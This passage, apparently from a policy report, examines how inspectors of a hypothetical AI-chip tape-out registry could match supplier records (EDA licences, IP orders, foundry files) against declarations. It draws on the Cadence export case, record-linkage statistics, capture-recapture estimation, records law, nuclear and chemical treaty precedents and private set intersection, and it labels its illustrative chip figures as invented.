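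A registry inspector would also need to know whether Phytium's declared tape-outs accounted for all the work done with CSCC's tools. If the university had designed a second chip and sent it to another foundry, Phytium's entries could have been used to explain the tool use and hide that chip. To check, the inspector would need to compare the IP blocks CSCC had licensed with those in Phytium's chips, and the dates of the seven-nanometer project with those of Phytium's tape-outs.

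### From sales files to evidence

Cadence's records became important evidence in the government's investigation. Emails showed what particular employees knew, and transaction records gave the dates and values for the 56 charges. Cadence also gave the government detailed presentations of its own findings and made employees available for interviews.

Cadence received only partial credit for cooperating because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it failed to obtain certain employee communications proactively or to arrange some relevant interviews with staff in China. The records it gave prosecutors came from outside China. The people who knew most about CSCC worked for Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, so some of the best evidence may have remained in China.

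The penalty gives other suppliers a reason to check their customers more carefully, but it came almost five years after the last sale to CSCC. A salesperson could earn several years of commissions in that time. Suppliers might also respond by putting less in writing. The plea agreement addresses this risk by requiring Cadence to have policies for preserving business records on messaging services that delete messages automatically.

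## Matching supplier records against the registry

Even with files as detailed as Cadence's, an inspector would have to decide whether each supplier record belongs to a tape-out in the registry. A shared reference number would make this easy, but an IP vendor's contract has no registry number. Matching records without a shared identifier is called record linkage, and statisticians have done it for decades, mostly with hospital files and censuses. Nobody has published an attempt to do it for a registry of chip designs, so most of the chip figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

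### Preparing the records

A program first has to put the records into a common form. It removes endings such as "Inc." and "Co., Ltd." from company names, converts Chinese names to a single romanization, and attaches any known former names and parent companies. It splits each address into number, street and city, so that a near-match like the Beiya Road address in Cadence's database still counts as some evidence. Near-matches are harder to find if the suppliers provide only encrypted records. Process names need a conversion table, because TSMC sells some versions of its five-nanometer process under names that contain a four.

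The dates in supplier records rarely match the registry exactly. A company may license an HBM interface a year or more before tape-out, so the program should check whether the gap between the two dates is plausible. A gap of 3 to 24 months might be plausible for an IP license, but a design-service firm's invoice for a tape-out should fall within a few weeks of the registry date.

The program then compares records in pairs. With 1,000 registry entries and 1,500 supplier records, there are 1.5 million pairs, nearly all of them obviously wrong. Linkage programs usually save time by comparing only records that share something, such as the foundry or the city. If a designer gave a false city, a search limited to records with the same city would miss the correct pair, so it is safer to repeat the search with a different shared field each time.

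One supplier record does not always correspond to one registry entry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same difficulty with transit matching, in which it compares reports of nuclear material shipped with reports of material received. In *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) note that one or several shipment reports may match one or several receipt reports. In chip design, one contract with a design-service firm might cover a chip and two corrected versions, each with its own hash in the registry. Six IP licenses might belong to a single chip.

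### Scoring a pair

The usual method for scoring possible matches comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, according to the survey *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). It uses two probabilities, m and u, for each field in a record. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for Splink, a free linkage program from the UK Ministry of Justice, defines m as the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same thing. Typing errors, changes of address and aliases all reduce m. The probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different things is u.

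Each field then gets one of two weights:

- If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u).
- If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

The program adds up the weights. Because the logarithm has base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong together.

Inspectors could estimate u from real data. If TSMC's 522 customers all taped out equally often, two unrelated records would name the same customer about 0.2 percent of the time. Large customers tape out much more often, so agreement on a famous name is weaker evidence than agreement on an obscure one. The other values in this table are invented:

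| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | 0.90 | 0.002 | +8.8 | −3.3 |
| Address | 0.80 | 0.005 | +7.3 | −2.3 |
| Foundry process | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Date within the expected interval | 0.85 | 0.25 | +1.8 | −2.3 |
| IP block | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |

The last field assumes that the registry entry lists the chip's licensed blocks, which the foundry could take from the IP tags at tape-out.

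Suppose the accelerator company reorganized during the project, so the IP vendor's contract has its old name and the registry entry has its new one. The address, process, date and block all agree. The score is −3.3 + 7.3 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 4.2 = 13.2.

Any two records are unlikely to match, so this score has to be combined with low starting odds. If the license belongs to one of 1,000 entries, the odds that it belongs to this one start at 1 to 999, or −10.0 on the same scale. Adding the score gives a total of 3.2. Since 2 to the power of 3.2 is about 9, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favor of a match, a probability of about 90 percent.

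The match would have been almost certain if the company name had also agreed, and its probability would have fallen to about 1 percent if the address had differed as well as the name. A designer that declares its chip could therefore still create an unmatched record if it gives its suppliers a different name and address from those it gives the registry.

Contact details may help with such cases. In Splink's worked example, two records disagree on date of birth and city but still have a 99.9 percent probability of being a match. Their shared email address contributes more to the match than any other field. The university email addresses in Cadence's support database could have been just as useful.

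Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, and in chip records they are not. Two unrelated designs with the same HBM interface are likely to use the same process too. If half of such pairs do, rather than 10 percent, agreement on the process is worth 0.9 points instead of 3.2, and the probability of a match in the example falls from 90 to about 65 percent. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives the example of a city, which is almost perfectly predictable from a postcode, and warns that such correlations are a particular problem when they affect all the fields. It also says that Splink is not designed to link tables that contain only a company name. A vendor's customer list would therefore be a poor basis for matching unless it included addresses, products and dates.

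### Which mistakes matter more

*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes the Fellegi–Sunter method, which sets two thresholds. The program accepts pairs of records above the upper threshold as matches and rejects those below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of false matches and missed matches, their rule leaves as few pairs as possible for review.

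A false match is more serious than a missed match because it can hide an undeclared tape-out. The program attaches the tape-out's supplier record to another chip's entry, and nobody looks at it again. A missed match creates a false alarm, which somebody can investigate. Inspectors should therefore set the upper threshold high and accept more manual work.

A high threshold would not catch a company that makes two similar accelerators and declares one. The supplier records for the secret chip would match the declared chip's entry almost perfectly on name, address, process and blocks. To find the second chip, the inspector has to count purchases, which works for IP contracts that each cover one project but not for EDA licenses. If the company bought an HBM interface twice under such contracts, one registry entry can account for only one of the purchases.

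With more than two sets of records, a program can also compare the suppliers with each other. *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) extends the method to several files at once and applies it to homicide records. For one record each from the registry, an EDA vendor and an IP vendor, there are five possibilities: all three match, none match, or only one of the three pairs matches. An inspector would be most interested when the two supplier records match each other and neither matches the registry.

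### How often treaty records fail to match

The IAEA receives reports of about 500,000 domestic and foreign transfers of nuclear material a year. Its software can automatically match about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). Staff have to match the rest by hand. Supplier records are more like the foreign transfers, because the supplier's record and the registry entry would come from organizations in different countries.

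Chemical weapons inspectors have even more trouble matching records. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both the exporting and the importing country to declare their trade in certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the figures. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies (OPCW 2025). The rate for 2019 was 71 percent, or 581 of 817 transfers, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

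Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Officials confuse liters with kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal mark. A shipment can also leave in December and arrive in January, creating a discrepancy in both years. In the explanations countries gave for 2015, the most common causes were differences in national rules and data collection, according to OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017).

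A chip registry would have similar problems. A designer might send a layout on December 30 that the foundry logs on January 4, or one country might register test chips that another exempts. The failure rate should still be well below 70 percent, because the chemical declarations have to agree on quantities, while the inspector only needs to confirm that a tape-out is in the registry. But the 3 percent in the calculation below may be optimistic, at least in the first few years.

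### What an unmatched record means

The significance of an unmatched record depends mainly on how close to manufacture it was created, but also on whether the matching record is missing from the registry or from the suppliers' files.

| Unmatched record | Most likely innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| EDA license or usage log without a registry entry | A canceled project, or a chip that the registry does not cover | Whether sign-off took place, and whether the foundry received a layout |
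| IP license without a registry entry | A canceled or unfinished project, or a chip declared under another name | Later IP tags and royalty reports for the same block |
| IP tag report without a registry entry | A clerical error, or a chip outside the rules | The foundry's mask order |
| Tape-out invoice without a registry entry | The design-service firm and its client used different names | The layout's hash, and who owns the chips |
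| Royalty report without a registry entry | A chip taped out before the registry began, or a product name that differs from the registered one | When the chip was taped out and where its wafers came from |
| Registry entry without an EDA record | A design-service firm's license, homemade tools or non-Western tools | Who did the layout |
| Registry entry without an IP record | The designer built its own blocks | Whether the layout contains licensed blocks without tags |
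| Registry entry without a royalty report | No royalty is due yet, or the licensee keeps poor records | Shipments, if the chip is important enough |

A registry entry without a supplier record shows a gap in the suppliers' records, not an undeclared tape-out, since the designer declared the chip. If IP vendors have records for 600 of 1,000 declared tape-outs, their records cover about 60 percent of ordinary designs. Inspectors could measure the coverage of EDA vendors and design-service firms in the same way. Coverage of undeclared designs could be much lower, because their owners have a reason to avoid suppliers.

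### Why most alarms would be false

In a hypothetical year, companies declare 1,000 tape-outs, and each leaves a supplier record. Companies also cancel 100 projects that have generated supplier records but not reached tape-out. Two tape-outs are undeclared, and each has a 70 percent chance of leaving a supplier record. An alarm is a project with a supplier record but no matching registry entry.

| Source of alarms | Calculation | Alarms |
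|---|---|---|
| Declared tape-outs that fail to match because of clerical errors | 3 percent of 1,000 | 30 |
| Canceled projects | All 100 | 100 |
| Undeclared tape-outs | 70 percent of 2 | 1.4 on average |
| Total | | 131.4 |

Only 1.4 of the 131.4 alarms are real, so an inspector who treated every alarm as evidence of cheating would be wrong about 99 percent of the time.

The list is still useful. If each of the two undeclared tape-outs independently has a 70 percent chance of being on it, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 percent. At two working days per alarm, one person could investigate every alarm in a little over a year, which is much less work than permanent inspections at every advanced fab.

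Better matching software would not improve the list much. Eliminating all 30 clerical errors would still leave the 100 canceled projects, and only 1.4 percent of alarms would be real. But the list could become far less useful if matching got worse. At the OPCW's 70 percent failure rate, the registry would produce 700 clerical alarms instead of 30, and only about one alarm in 570 would be real.

The share of real alarms also depends on how many tape-outs go undeclared, which the inspector does not know. With 20 undeclared tape-outs instead of 2, about 10 percent of alarms would be real. An alarm therefore justifies more suspicion in a country where inspectors have already found violations.

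### Questions that shorten the list

Inspectors could resolve most of the clerical errors without asking anyone. When a declared tape-out fails to match, it leaves one unmatched record in the registry and another in a supplier's files. An analyst can look for pairs that agree except for a misspelled name or a wrong date. Canceled projects and undeclared tape-outs have no counterpart in the registry. Suppose this search resolves 28 of the 30 clerical errors, again an invented figure.

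Next the inspector asks the foundries whether they ordered masks for each remaining design. For 90 of the 100 canceled projects, the foundry finds no mask order that could match. The other 10 belong to customers with several similar chips, so the answer is unclear. An honest foundry would confirm ordering masks for the undeclared tape-outs. The list now contains 2 clerical errors, 10 unclear cancellations and an average of 1.4 undeclared tape-outs. About 10 percent of these 13.4 alarms are real, and the list is short enough for the inspector to compare the layouts directly.

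If the foundry is helping to hide the tape-outs, it will deny having ordered the masks. The inspector will then clear the undeclared chips along with the 90 canceled projects. Checking 10 of the cleared projects at random would give only about a one-in-nine chance of including any particular hidden chip. The inspector would do better to start with projects that have records from late in the design process, such as a support request during sign-off, and to seek confirmation from an independent mask shop or packaging company. Frazar and colleagues similarly suggest giving every attempted match of nuclear material a graded score, which could help inspectors decide where to go.

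Follow-up questions need prompt answers. Gilligan and colleagues say that open nuclear transfers become harder to resolve over time, and that leaving them open for "months, years, or even decades" should not be acceptable. They recommend that each country have one contact point, with an email address that stays the same when the staff change. A registry would need the same kind of contact point at each foundry and supplier, because project managers may have left by the time an inspector asks about a chip.

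Some questions will never get a satisfactory answer. OPCW's reply form, for example, has an option for countries that have checked their figures and found no error. The discrepancy rate barely changed between 2019 and 2023, although OPCW kept following up, which suggests that a standard form does little to prevent new errors.

Persistent questioning has nevertheless uncovered omissions. OPCW inspectors spent a decade asking about gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Syria submitted 20 amendments, which added a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six chemical agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised. Questions about a chip registry would need faster answers, because an accelerator would be obsolete within a few years.

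Preventing the false alarms would be better. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* proposes adding a common container number to nuclear transfer reports so that software can match more of them. Chip designers could similarly be required to put a registry number on their IP orders and tape-out invoices. They could obtain the number when a project starts and later report either a tape-out or a cancellation. In the invented year, this would account for the 100 canceled projects and leave few alarms except those caused by clerical errors and real violations. Companies would probably object, because the registry would then contain their plans for unfinished chips. A violator could also falsely report a cancellation, so inspectors would need to check some reported cancellations.

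### What several suppliers add

Inspectors are more likely to find an undeclared chip if they can check several kinds of records. Suppose, for illustration, that they would find 60 percent of undeclared tape-outs in EDA vendors' records, 50 percent in IP vendors' records and 40 percent in design-service firms' records. If the chances of finding a tape-out in each are independent, inspectors would miss 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent, of undeclared tape-outs and find the other 88 percent.

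Assuming independence overstates the combined chance, because a team that knows enough to avoid an IP vendor will probably try to avoid the other suppliers too. If half of violators avoid all three, and the rates above apply only to the rest, the combined chance falls from 88 percent to 44 percent.

A serious chip program needs several tape-outs, but these raise the overall chance of detection much less if the same violators avoid the suppliers every time. If each tape-out has an independent 44 percent chance of detection, three give an 82 percent chance of at least one detection. If a careful half of violators always avoid the suppliers, inspectors would catch none of them and nearly all of the rest, so the overall chance could never exceed 50 percent, however many chips violators make.

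The records may also overlap. Synopsys and Cadence each hold both EDA and IP files, so one false customer name could hide a design in both. If 60, 50 and 40 percent were the rates for all violators, including careful ones, and the overlap were complete, the IP vendors and design-service firms would reveal only tape-outs that the EDA vendors had already revealed. The combined chance would be 60 percent, the same as with the EDA records alone. Without evidence about the overlap, an inspector could say only that the combined chance was between 60 and 100 percent.

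The problem is especially serious because inspectors would have to estimate these rates from declared tape-outs, so the estimates would measure how well the records cover companies with nothing to hide.

### Estimating how many designs are on no list

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second group. If 60 percent of the second group have marks, they infer that they marked about 60 percent of all the fish.

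The same reasoning works with lists. Suppose that IP tag reports show 60 designs taped out in a year, and design-service firms' invoices show 50. After matching, the inspector finds that 30 designs are on both. The first list therefore contains 30 of the 50 designs on the second, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all designs, there must be 100 in total:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different designs, so an estimated 20 are on neither. The inspector would then compare the estimated total of 100 with the registry. If the registry contained only 90 designs of the same kind, about 10 would appear to be undeclared.

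Both lists must consist of actual tape-outs. EDA licenses would be unsuitable because many belong to canceled projects. The matching also has to be accurate. If the program misses 6 of the 30 shared designs, the estimated total rises from 100 to 125, and the number on neither list rises from 20 to 39. Clerical errors could therefore make it look as if there were many secret chips. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) uses related methods to estimate how many victims of violence are missing from every list. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains that the group has people label some pairs of records as matches or non-matches instead of relying on software alone.

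The registry itself can serve as one of the lists for estimating total tape-outs only if firms that lie to it are no more careful with their suppliers than other firms are. Suppose the registry contains 1,000 tape-outs, of which suppliers can confirm 700, and two more are undeclared. If undeclared tape-outs leave supplier records as often as declared ones, suppliers will have records of 1.4 of them on average. The estimate is then 1,000 × 701.4 / 700, which correctly gives 1,002. If undeclared tape-outs leave records only a tenth of the time, the average estimate is 1,000.3, which misses most of them.

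### Designs that could never appear

The two-list estimate assumes that every design has the same chance of appearing on a given list. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that this assumption can bias the result in arbitrary ways when some cases are easier to find than others. Suppose a government program tapes out 40 chips in addition to the 100 designs above, using its own tools, blocks and fab, so that none of them appears on either list. The lists still contain 60 and 50 designs and share 30, so the estimate remains 100, although the true total is 140.

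No calculation based on these lists can distinguish the two situations, because both produce the same data. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that cases with a very small chance of appearing cause almost as much trouble as those with none. It derives the error of an estimator that is given each listed case's chance of appearing and counts a case with a 1 percent chance as 100 cases. If 100 designs each have an 80 percent chance of being on at least one list, the formula gives a typical error of about 5 designs. If 10 of them instead have a 1 percent chance, it rises to about 32. Most of the time none of the 10 appears and the estimate is too low, but occasionally one does and the estimate is far too high.

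Johndrow and colleagues recommend estimating only the "observable population", the cases whose chance of appearing is above some chosen minimum. For a registry, this would mean estimating how many designs went through the ordinary commercial supply chain and making no claim about designs outside it.

An inspector with only two lists cannot tell whether designs on one are especially likely to be on the other. Adding a third list creates overlaps that show some of these connections, so a statistical model can allow for them. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, makes a standard assumption, roughly that the connection between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases not on it. Nobody can check this directly, because it involves cases that are on no list.

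Suppose the three kinds of supplier described earlier, with detection rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent, keep independent records, and there are 100 undeclared designs. On average, 12 designs will appear on all three lists, 38 on exactly two and 38 on exactly one. To estimate how many are missing from all three lists, the standard formula multiplies the number on all three by the three single-list counts (18, 12 and 8), then divides by the three two-list counts (18, 12 and 8). This correctly gives 12. If there are another 100 designs whose owners avoided every supplier, the lists stay the same and the formula still gives 12, but 112 designs are missing.

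## Legal access to the records and protection of trade secrets

Inspectors would need access to suppliers' records before they could match them. Suppliers promise their customers confidentiality, and no international body can order Synopsys or TSMC to disclose records. A national government can, within limits, so access would depend on where each record is held and whether the law there requires the supplier to keep it.

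### What US exporters have to keep

The United States has power over the largest collection of records because Synopsys and Cadence both have their headquarters in California. The Export Administration Regulations' *Period of retention* requires exporters to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any re-export they know about, and the end of the transaction. The duty covers contracts, correspondence and financial records, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also lists the vetting form that foundries complete for authorized chip designers.

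Suppose a US vendor completes a sale by delivering an HBM interface to a foreign designer in March 2027. The vendor may discard its records of the sale in March 2032. If the designer also rents layout tools from the vendor until January 2030, the vendor must keep that contract until January 2035. An inspector who first suspected an undeclared chip in 2033 could count on finding the tool contract but not the order for the HBM interface, which would be better evidence.

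The five-year retention period may get longer. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials explain that it matches the time limit for prosecuting violations. When Congress doubled the limit for sanctions violations, the Treasury Department extended its record-keeping rule to ten years from March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC to Extend Required Recordkeeping Timelines in March* (2024). A House bill would set a ten-year limit for export-control violations, as would U.S. Congress' *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), introduced in the Senate in August. If either became law, BIS would probably lengthen its retention period to match.

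The larger problem is that these rules cover only exports. When Synopsys licenses a tool to a California company for use in California, it normally exports nothing, so the rules don't require it to keep the contract. Synopsys will keep the contract for billing and tax, but it could delete delivery records and support messages much sooner. An American designer does export something when it sends a layout to TSMC, but the designer, which is the company under suspicion, keeps that record. Export law therefore preserves better evidence about foreign designers than about American ones, and other parties to an agreement would notice the difference.

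According to *Producing and inspecting records* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), US officials may ask anyone located in the United States to produce the required records for inspection and copying. They encourage voluntary cooperation first and can issue a subpoena if it fails, as BIS did with Cadence in 2021. An international inspector has no such right. US law restricts what BIS may share from license applications and investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. An agreement would need either that finding or a new law.

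### What foundries withheld in 2021

A government can also request information without requiring it. The US Commerce Department did this during the 2021 chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) invited American and foreign companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire by November 8. The questionnaire asked chipmakers to list the top three customers for each of their most backlogged products, and the Bureau promised not to publish confidential business information.

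The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had "other tools in our tool box", according to Reuters (2021). The Japan Times (2021) reported that these might include the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the US government broad powers over industry. Taiwan's government said it would back its companies against unreasonable requests.

TSMC submitted one public questionnaire and two restricted documents to the US Commerce Department. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reports that the public questionnaire gave TSMC's revenue and the shares of different chip types in its production, but left out customer names and inventories. TSMC said its response disclosed no customer-specific information, but outsiders can't check the restricted documents. The Nation Thailand's *Samsung,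 SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) reports that Samsung said it had discussed the request with the department and withheld customer information because its contracts did not allow disclosure. Asia Business Daily reported that the department relaxed its request and accepted figures for whole industries, such as cars or phones, in place of customer names.

Industry totals were good enough for studying a shortage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker, and uses them to identify which kinds of chips were scarcest. A registry inspector would need the customer names that TSMC and Samsung say they held back. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary request would fail to obtain those names. It provides little evidence of how foundries would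 respond to a legal order, because the department's account of the results doesn't mention one.

An order would probably have removed Samsung's stated objection. Confidentiality clauses commonly let a supplier disclose what the law requires, although a particular contract may not recognize a foreign government's order. Each party to a chip agreement could therefore pass a law requiring suppliers in its territory to give specified records to the registry. The law would also have to deal with the many contracts that require a supplier to warn the customer before disclosing anything, because a designer with an undeclared chip could delete its usage logs once warned.

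### Laws that forbid disclosure

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars companies and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan and suspend its business if a violation has serious consequences. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule, which could apply to the user names in a usage log. The Anti-Espionage Law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests". That phrase is vague enough that an employee of a Chinese design-service firm might reasonably refuse to send an inspector even a list of projects.

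Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it doesn't by itself prevent Cadence from disclosing a copy in California. But other Chinese rules restrict which data a company may send abroad. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a foreign law-enforcement agency under Article 36. But the article directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A chip agreement could therefore include a standing approval for particular kinds of records. If every request needed separate approval, a government that wanted to hide a chip could delay granting it.

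Britain, like China, has a law of this kind. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to comply with certain foreign demands for commercial documents. Arm might therefore have to refuse a US or Chinese order to hand over its contracts, and a British law implementing the agreement would be a safer basis for access.

| Records | Main location | Government that could order disclosure | Particular difficulty |
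|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys's and Cadence's licenses and IP orders | United States | United States | Export rules miss most sales to American designers |
| Siemens EDA's licenses | United States, with a German parent | United States and Germany | European privacy law may protect user names |
| Arm's contracts and royalty reports | Britain | Britain | Arm China has the details of most Chinese customers |
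| TSMC's, Global Unichip's and Alchip's files | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan may be unable to join the agreement |
| VeriSilicon's and Arm China's files | China | China | Disclosure may need Chinese approval |

Taiwan's diplomatic status is a particular problem because its companies hold the best records. Taiwan belongs to neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, and China would probably object to its signing a chip agreement as a state. But the IAEA still applies nuclear safeguards in Taiwan, under an arrangement that includes the United States. A chip registry could copy that arrangement, though China might not want the United States as the intermediary.

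### How two treaties collect trade records

Governments have already accepted some international reporting of their companies' trade. The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a country can add to its ordinary IAEA safeguards, and more than 140 countries have one in force. It requires the government to report exports of listed nuclear equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. Each report gives the item, the quantity, the date of export, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the details.

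If HBM interfaces were on such a list, the US government would report their sale to foreign designers. A delivery on January 10 would appear in a report due by May 30. Since the designer might need another year to reach tape-out, the registry would have plenty of warning. But the chip agreement would have to go further than the nuclear rule and require reports of domestic sales. Otherwise, a sale by an American vendor to an American designer would again go unreported.

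The IAEA also receives information that companies volunteer, with their governments' agreement. It began seeking this information after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, which had supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A manufacturer that turns down a suspicious order for vacuum pumps can pass on the buyer's name and request. The government's export reports would not include the order, because no export took place. An IP vendor could similarly report a request for an HBM interface from a company with no public record. This only works if the vendor notices the problem and is willing to report it. Cadence's finance staff noticed that Central South CAD Center had no public record, but Cadence continued to supply it.

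Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing countries each declare their trade as annual totals for each chemical and trading partner. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) says that the UK's declarations draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies. According to the Stimson Center, a discrepancy arises if one country declares an export above the threshold and the other declares no import, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold.

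According to OPCW, 70 percent of the larger transfers declared for 2023 had discrepancies, and these involved 89 countries, so the problem was widespread. Besides the unit errors and year-end shipments described earlier, causes include companies mistaking one chemical for another, or reporting the weight of a whole mixture when only part of it is a listed chemical. OPCW also describes exporters who name a country that the goods only passed through, and countries that don't know about shipments entering their free ports.

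Differences in national reporting rules can make countries' declared totals disagree even if every company follows the law. Suppose several companies in one country each export a few hundred kilograms of a chemical, and that country requires reports only for exports of a tonne or more. The importing country counts everything and declares a larger total. A chip registry could have the same problem if one country required reports of every HBM interface and another required reports only from vendors with large sales.

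OPCW's inspections provide further evidence of honest mistakes. Of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, 108 ended with a recommendation that the country add information to its declarations. Three inspections took place at plants that were only subject to inspection because of errors in their declarations. Some discrepancies could still be deliberate, since OPCW learns many of the causes from the countries involved.

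The chemical system is still a good model for cross-border sales, because hiding a sale requires false declarations by two countries. If an American vendor sells an IP block to a Chinese designer, the United States can report the sale and China can register the chip. The main weakness of this model for chips is that the vendor and designer are often in the same country, so one government would supply both accounts.

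### How private set intersection works

Inspectors might get around some confidentiality rules by comparing lists without reading them. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, lets two parties find the identifiers their lists share while hiding the others. One common method relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order.

Suppose the registry has entries for projects A and B, and an IP vendor has records for A and C. Both use the same public function to turn each project's identifier into a number: 4 for A, 25 for B and 12 for C. They agree on a prime number, 47. The registry chooses a secret exponent, 3, and the vendor chooses 5. To mask a number, each party raises it to the power of its secret exponent, divides the result by 47 and keeps the remainder.

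1. The registry masks 4 and 25, which gives 17 and 21, and sends these to the vendor.
2. The vendor masks them again with its own exponent and returns 34 and 36 in the same order.
3. The vendor masks its own numbers, 4 and 12, which gives 37 and 14, and sends these to the registry in random order.
4. The registry masks them again and gets 34 and 18.
5. The registry compares the two doubly masked lists and finds 34 on both. Since the vendor kept the order in step 2, the registry knows that 34 stands for project A.

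| Project | On whose list | Starting number | After one mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 4 | 17 (registry), 37 (vendor) | 34 |
| B | Registry | 25 | 21 | 36 |
| C | Vendor | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The registry sees only 14 and 18 for project C, and it would need the vendor's exponent to work back to 12. With a prime as small as 47, it could instantly try every exponent, but real systems use numbers so large that this would be impractical. The registry does learn how many records the vendor has, unless the vendor adds dummy records.

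Private set intersection hides the records that don't match, which are the ones inspectors are looking for. If a vendor has 150 projects and 135 are in the registry, inspectors can't see the other 15. The parties could reverse their roles so that the vendor learns which records match, and the law could require it to report the remaining 15. Most of those would probably be canceled projects, so customers who had done nothing wrong would lose some of their secrecy. The vendor would also learn that the 135 matching chips had reached tape-out, which might help its sales staff.

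Nor does the method check that either list is complete. A vendor that deleted a customer's record beforehand would get a perfectly valid result.

### Guessable identifiers and inconsistent names

The identifiers need to be hard to guess. If the two parties simply exchanged ordinary hashes of the customer, process and month, a laptop could reveal every record on the vendor's list in about a second. TSMC's 522 customers, 20 processes and 36 months give only 375,840 possible combinations, so the laptop could hash them all and compare the results with the list.

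Secret exponents prevent this kind of search, but a dishonest registry could still add a false entry to its own list, guessing a particular company, process and month, and see whether it matched one on the vendor's list. Limiting the size of the registry's list would help, since a registry with 1,000 tape-outs has no good reason to submit 375,840 entries. It would be better for an independent body to sign each genuine entry and for the vendor's software to reject unsigned ones.

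Inconsistent names are another problem, because the public function gives unrelated numbers for "Co., Ltd." and "Co. Ltd.", and a missing comma would prevent a match. The parties can standardize punctuation first, but that wouldn't connect Central South CAD Center with the National University of Defense Technology. The scoring method for uncertain matches doesn't work on masked numbers either, because it depends on which parts of two records agree.

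Some systems get around this by encoding a name as overlapping pairs of letters, so that similar names produce similar codes. These codes preserve more of the information an attacker can use, and researchers have recovered names from them by looking for frequent patterns.

### An auditor or a shared project number

An independent auditor could read the original records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could spot two differently named customers sharing an email address, and compare the customer list with invoices and bank receipts to see whether anyone had removed a record. The inspectors would then receive only the unexplained cases. Such audits would be familiar to the industry, since suppliers already accept outside accountants and Arm has audit rights over its licensees. But the auditor's notes would contain several companies' plans, which would make them a target for intelligence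 services interested in chips.

Putting a shared project number on IP orders and invoices, as suggested earlier to remedy false alarms, would also make private set intersection much more useful. The number would be the same in every file and, if the registry issued long random numbers, practically impossible to guess. Sequential numbers would be a mistake, because anyone who had seen 1,204 could guess 1,205.

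A designer with a secret project could reuse the project number of a declared one. The vendor's record would then match the registry, and private set intersection would not reveal the copying. An auditor might notice the same number on orders for two different processes, or on two orders whose contracts each cover one chip. It would therefore make sense to match most records by project number and give the auditor the duplicates, the missing numbers and a random sample of the rest.

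### When one side has most of the records

Even a well-protected system would give the parties unequal access. The United States could order Synopsys and Cadence to produce records about Chinese and American designers, and China could not. If the United States passed on only the records that incriminated Chinese companies, China would have no way to tell whether the withheld records contained similar evidence about American ones.

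The reaction to the 2021 questionnaire suggests how seriously China would take a registry's requests for company records. The Japan Times reported that some people in China worried the United States would use TSMC's answers to sanction Chinese companies. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN headlined its report *Top chip firms surrender to U.S. request in submitting data* (2021). An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance* saw little threat, because the companies had protected their customers' information. That reassurance would not apply to a registry, which would have to ask for this information.

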